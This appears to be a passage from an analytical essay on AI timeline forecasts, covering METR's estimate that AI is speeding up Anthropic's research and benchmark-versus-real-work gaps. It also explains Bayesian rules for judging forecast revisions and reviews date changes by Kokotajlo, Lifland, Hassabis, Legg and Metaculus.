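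Some evidence about the later part came in November from four METR researchers who had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They therefore moved their own dates earlier.

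The acceleration surprised even people known for predicting early dates. Kokotajlo had given developments like these about a 4% chance, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by thezvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which critics see as a reason to doubt its independence. METR judged the pace from scores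 on well-specified tests, and a system could improve twice as fast on those tests without doing so on less clearly defined work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's time horizons and *AI 2027* with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. In the untidy work of real research, AI systems could reliably handle only much shorter tasks than either source implied. The gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of internal task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts required. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy problems because a machine has to be able to mark the answers.

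His evidence covers two companies and only a few months of growth. He used little data from Anthropic, the subject of METR's report, because it has not published comparable figures. The two findings therefore don't directly contradict each other, and could both be right if AI is improving faster on tests than in everyday research. In that case, the August grade of 70% to 90% for *AI 2027* would be too high, because its scenario depends on AI doing real research without help.

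### Forecasts of little change

Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in GDP and employment, and those forecasts have done well. Of his own forecasts, the one Todd thinks may prove too high is $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

The economic forecast deserves less credit than its accuracy suggests. National output and employment rarely change abruptly, so almost anyone would have thought it very likely that they would change little within 18 months. More importantly, the forecast doesn't distinguish people who expect general AI soon from those who don't. Todd thought AGI quite possible by 2030 and still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. If both sides gave the same outcome a probability of about 95%, its occurrence isn't evidence for either side.

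Forecasts for the years to 2030 differ more, so grading them will be more informative. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the technology workers, economists and professional forecasters surveyed expected large advances in AI by 2030. They thought AI could raise growth to levels not seen since the Second World War and push people out of the labour force, but only in the fastest scenarios. Experts on the LEAP panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

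### Do early benchmarks mean early general AI?

Many people conclude from results like these that general AI will also come sooner than forecasters think. The crudest version of the argument assumes that one forecast is wrong by the same proportion as another. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to take about five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, in 2030, but it reached 94% in thirteen months. If the wait for general AI shrank in the same proportion, LEAP's date of 2050 would become 2031.

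When a forecast for general AI is adjusted for past errors, the new date depends entirely on which error one picks. Events were taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as *AI 2027* had predicted, according to its August grading, and applying that ratio would make its dates for general AI later. AI reached the school-essay milestone in the year the 2016 survey predicted, and applying that result would leave the date unchanged. No one has shown that errors in forecasting a mathematics test predict errors in forecasting every kind of intellectual work.

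Correcting LEAP's date in this way also counts some results twice. The panel gave its 2050 date in April and May 2026, when members could already see that AI had passed 40% on FrontierMath and 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro. Only results since then can be new evidence against that date.

The panelists drew a much weaker conclusion from the surprises. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

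How much someone should change their forecast depends on how likely the early results were if general AI is still far off. Suppose a person gave general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2036, and thinks that results like those of 2025 and 2026 were 90% likely if it is coming by then. If she thinks they were also 60% likely if it isn't, because AI can do brilliantly on tests while lacking some essential ability, they favour early arrival by 1.5 to 1 and her 30% should become 39%. If she thinks they were only 30% likely without early arrival, it should become 56%. The earlier argument about missing abilities is therefore a disagreement about how likely these results were if general AI isn't coming by 2036.

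The survey record is a reason to keep that number fairly high. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks had almost no relationship to the order in which it did, and AI could write essays before it could win at *Angry Birds*. When progress is that uneven, rapid gains in one subject are weak evidence of progress in the slowest one, and general AI can't arrive until AI has mastered the slowest. Naam's figures show that progress is also uneven within a single subject, since AI does much better on software tests than in the daily work those tests are supposed to represent.

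Early revenue, on the other hand, suggests that the gains weren't confined to benchmarks, because customers wouldn't pay $100 billion a year for AI that only did well on tests. But it is far from proof that AI can do most jobs, since a company can sell a lot of help with programming and writing alone.

Results in AI research are especially important because they could bring other abilities forward. If AI systems double the speed at which people improve AI, work on memory, robotics and learning from few examples may also go faster, including work on whatever is now furthest behind. A mathematics score has no such direct effect, so METR's estimate for Anthropic is more relevant to the date of general AI than FrontierMath is, and the redactions matter more. Even a true doubling would halve only the part of the wait that depends on research. Time spent running experiments on physical robots or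 waiting for new data centres might hardly shrink.

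## Judging forecasters who change their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for general AI later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. In April, August and November 2026, he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier. A forecaster who changes dates in response to evidence is a better guide than one who never does, though critics often treat changes like these as proof that the forecaster never knew anything. Readers can judge a change by asking what the forecaster learned and whether it justified a move of that size.

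### The rule for rational changes

A forecaster's probability should already allow for the news she expects. Suppose Marta, the invented forecaster with the table of dates, gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If she is confident that next year's results will raise her estimate to 40%, she should say 40% now.

More exactly, her possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average zero. A likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large one in the other. In Marta's table, general AI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2027. If it arrives that year, her 30% rises to 100%. If it doesn't, her 30% falls to 25/95, or 26.3%. The average is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 26.3% = 30%, so she follows the rule even though she knows her probability will most likely fall a little.

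The rule applies differently to median dates. Marta's median is the end of 2031. If 2027 and 2028 pass without general AI and she learns nothing else, her median moves to late 2033. A critic should therefore subtract this automatic shift before accusing her of retreating.

### Augenblick and Rabin's test

An outsider can check a series of probabilities without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

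To prove this, suppose today's probability is *p* and tomorrow's is *q*. The rule above requires the average of *q* to be *p*, so the average squared change is the average of *q*², minus *p*². This equals the average fall in uncertainty, from *p* − *p*² to *q* − *q*². When the question closes, the probability is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty is left, so expected movement over the whole forecast is *p*(1 − *p*). For Marta's 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

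| Outcome | Chance | Marta's probabilities, year by year | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2027 | 5% | 30%, 100% | 0.490 |
| Arrival in 2028 | 10% | 30%, 26.3%, 100% | 0.544 |
| Arrival in 2029 | 15% | 30%, 26.3%, 17.6%, 100% | 0.687 |
| No arrival by the end of 2029 | 70% | 30%, 26.3%, 17.6%, 0% | 0.040 |

Weighted by their chances, the four movements average 0.21. Other news would change her route, but not the average.

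A forecaster who moves much more than this is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before, and one who moves much less is probably clinging to her first opinion. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, they moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

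A single series of forecasts has to move an extreme amount before it is strong evidence that the forecaster moves too much. For a forecast that starts at 50%, expected movement is 0.25, and the draft shows that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. Exceeding that would take seventeen swings between 30% and 70%. Simulations in the draft suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would take nine swings. A forecaster who went from 50% to 20% and back up to 55% would have a movement of only 0.21. One such reversal looks embarrassing in a headline but is quite normal for someone who is learning. A single series also can't show that a forecaster moves too little.

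The test also needs probabilities for one fixed event, such as general AI by the end of 2030. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no such limit for a series of expected values, because one can't tell how large a change is without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Median dates have the same problem. A move from 2030 to 2040 is small for someone whose probability is spread over two centuries, but large for someone who was nearly sure of 2030. The test therefore can't be applied to forecasters who publish only dates.

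*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will move their dates too much after routine model releases and too little after the rare results that are strong evidence. Nobody has yet tested this on forecasts of general AI.

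### "Always 20 years away"

A broader complaint is that forecasters have always said general AI is 20 years away. A forecaster who assumes it has the same chance of arriving each year can repeat that estimate forever without contradicting herself, as with the 20-sided die discussed earlier. For a median of 20 years, the yearly chance is about 3.4%, because the chance of it not arriving within 20 years is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%.

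She loses credibility as the years pass without general AI. Her forecast gave each 20-year period a 50% chance of passing without it, so sixty such years had a chance of 0.5³, or 12.5%. That outcome isn't unlikely enough to refute her forecast. But a rival who had put the yearly chance of arrival at 0.5% would have given the same sixty years a 74% chance, so the evidence favours the rival by about 6 to 1.

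An honest forecaster would have started out unsure of the yearly chance. If she had found those two figures equally credible, her median would have been about 46 years away at the start and about 109 years away after sixty years without general AI. To keep predicting a 20-year wait, she would therefore have needed encouraging evidence to offset those sixty years. AI has made plenty of progress, so the prediction may be reasonable, but a critic can fairly ask which results justify it.

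The complaint also doesn't match the record. Only about a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected gave a date around 20 years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI has shrunk by an average of more than three years for every year since 2016.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

The *AI 2027* forecasters have left an unusually full record of their changing dates. The table shows the median dates of two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. From 2024 on, the forecast event is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row moves both medians a year and a half earlier, the shift reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

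| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The older entries are less comparable than they look because they are for different events. Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI. During 2020, Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 to 2030, but the 2050 figure is a guess based on the 40% chance he gave HLMI by 2040, and the 2030 figure was for the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. Part of the 20-year drop may therefore come from the change in what he was forecasting.

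Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025 (the table omits two of the steps). If moves in either direction were equally likely, five in the same direction would happen only one time in 16, so he may have been reacting too slowly. He had deliberately started with a late date because he thought people drawn to AI were biased towards early ones. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which is a reason others can check. He moved three times in 2024 and says he has forgotten exactly why he made the first two moves, though he attributes the second partly to spending time with people who expected general AI sooner. Other people's opinions can be evidence, but nobody can now tell whether these were. He gives specific reasons for the third move, in December. Early versions of a forecasting model gave earlier dates than he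 expected, and scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, were higher than he would have guessed.

The moves to later dates in 2025 also had clear reasons. Kokotajlo was persuaded by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. In August, he moved to a later date again after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was about three and a half hours. The time horizon METR measures was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but less than Greenblatt had thought it might. A forecaster can reasonably move to a later date even when progress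 is faster than ever, if she had expected it to be faster still.

In April 2026, the two forecasters moved their dates for an Automated Coder earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of their reasons concerned measurements. New models had continued the fast trend, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months on a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time. He risked counting some of the evidence twice, because the same model's results had already raised the trend.

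In its August update, AI Futures Project changed what it was forecasting. It admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and from then on it assumed that development would go as fast as technically possible. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect general AI to arrive later than the published dates. Comparing those dates with the ones from before August may mean comparing forecasts made under different assumptions.

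The largest revision came in November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. This means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had given this less than a 4% chance.

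They responded to the surprise by keeping only the simulated futures from their published model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering a published model's simulations is sensible in that it gives forecasters less freedom to choose how far to move their dates. But a model that had just assigned a 4% probability to what happened is a doubtful guide to what comes next, and they reached no firm conclusion about why it had failed. The low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, would also have justified a much smaller change.

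thezvi argued that anyone who made a major revision after the METR report must have been mistaken before it. That goes too far, because well-calibrated forecasters see their 4% events happen one time in 25, and they should make large changes when it happens. The more specific version of the criticism is better. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, and company researchers had been saying similar things for months. People who ignored those statements and then moved sharply when METR confirmed them had given too little weight to evidence they already had. They may have had grounds for distrusting a company's account of itself, but the company's statements should still have moved them part of the way.

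### Reversals that come from the reporting

In early 2026, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted date for a possible catastrophe. He had moved his dates later, but the reports exaggerated the change. They compared the old modal date, 2027, with the output of a new model that used median settings. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was displaying Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025, but the change looks like three and a half years if his new median is compared with the 2027 mode.

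Even the mode is ambiguous for a scenario. In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's writers says that the scenario was close to most of their modal dates. A reader replies that they built it by repeatedly choosing the most likely next development, which makes the whole story too fast. For example, a process might have three stages in a row, each with a constant chance of ending at any moment and an average length of one year. Each stage is most likely to end right after it begins, so a story built from the most likely steps would take no time. But the last stage is most likely to end two years after the start of the first.

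Mixing up milestones can also hide a real change. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues. In November, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A journalist who called both of these "AI that replaces AI developers" would report that Kokotajlo's date had hardly moved, when his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder milestone, had moved at least a year earlier.

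### Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives ranges in interviews without probabilities. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports the forecasts he made in December 2025 and October 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports the two he made in between.

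| Date of interview | Wait | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| April 2026 | "Very likely" within five years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The passage of ten months alone would have turned "five to ten years" into roughly "four to nine". The rest of the change is a real revision. Most of it seems to have happened between December and April, when the early edge of Hassabis's range became a date by which AGI was very likely. The October headlines did not show this, because they compared "two to three years" with "three to five". Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) made that comparison, while Tom's Guide went back to "five to ten". Both are accurate,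 but Tom's Guide readers would think he had changed his mind far more.

Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That is fine as a description of the past year, but if he expects to keep updating in the same direction, he should choose a nearer date now.

Hassabis's reasons are harder to assess than Kokotajlo's. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with AI agents. But in April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve, and the October reports don't mention solutions to any of them. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously, so listeners can't treat every phrase as a measured forecast. The definition of AGI also varies between reports. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*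 describes it as human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", which is easier to achieve than human-level cognition across all of them. Hassabis has proposed a test in which an AI would have to make Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what was known in 1901, which most people would find much harder than meeting either standard.

### Shane Legg and Metaculus

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has kept his date near 2028 for more than a decade, and now gives a 50% chance of minimal AGI by then. Keeping the same date requires evidence, just as changing it does, though many people admire the steadiness. At the end of 2011, a hypothetical forecaster might have given even odds of general AI by the end of 2028, assuming a constant yearly chance of about 4%. If she had learned nothing by the end of 2025 except that general AI had not arrived, her median should have moved to 2042.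 To keep it at 2028, she would need to have learned enough to raise the yearly chance to about 21%.

She would need much less if she had always expected general AI to arrive close to 2028. Suppose she had given only a 20% chance of arrival before 2026 and a 30% chance of arrival from 2026 through 2028. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would now be 30/80, or 37.5%, and modest good news could restore the 50%. An unchanged date can therefore reflect a good early forecast, good news that happened to offset the years without general AI, or stubbornness. To tell which applies to Legg, we need the probabilities he gave over the years, and we need to check that his older statements were about something as undemanding as minimal AGI.

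By contrast, Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report. A shift that large suggests that its users' 2020 forecasts were too late, though new users with different opinions may account for some of it. Between 2025 and 2026, however, the site's date for "weakly general" AI moved later.

These two changes are compatible. When a median is only a couple of years away, the coming year usually holds a large share of the probability, so the median moves noticeably later if that year passes without arrival. A forecast that put little probability on that year hardly changes. The question on weakly general AI also requires one system to pass a particular set of tests, so the date can slip because nobody has run them. It would be a mistake to report such a delay as Metaculus forecasters "losing faith in AGI", because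 it concerns one set of tests rather than their view of general AI.

### Do qualitative views change?

Kokotajlo's published history has no figure for 2013 to 2017. He thought then that AGI might well arrive in his lifetime, but he and his colleagues could find no record of a number. He may have changed his mind several times in those years, or not at all. Changes to most qualitative views are just as hard to trace, so people who hold them escape the criticism Kokotajlo gets for changing his dates.

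Someone can revise a forecast substantially and still state it in the same words. Suppose a person agreed with the White House committee in 2016 and, on the strict reading, gave general AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Ten years without arrival should have lowered that chance to about 3%. If AI's progress has instead led her to raise it to 30%, with a median arrival date of 2047, she has changed her mind a great deal, but in 2026 she can still truthfully say that general AI is probably decades away. Another person may say the same thing in 2026 only because he said it in 2016, and so postpone his earliest date by ten years without noticing.

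Some forecasters reverse their views publicly, as Yoshua Bengio did, but more often the signs of a changed view are indirect. A sceptic may drop translation from his list of things AI can't do and add long-term memory, or start to support safety research that he used to call premature. Either can be a sound response to evidence, but readers can't tell from the list alone whether his expected date has changed.

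The simplest check is to ask the same person the same question every year, with a fixed event and deadline, such as the chance of general AI by the end of 2036, and to ask the reason for any change. A reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* wanted such reasons even from forecasters who publish numbers, and said that their disagreements with their "past selves" would be more interesting than their new dates. Some changes will have no outside cause. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster described his dates as close to Kokotajlo's on one milestone and Lifland's on others, then corrected himself after looking at his own numbers more carefully, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Views stated only in words are probably no more stable, and the people who hold them have no numbers to check them against.
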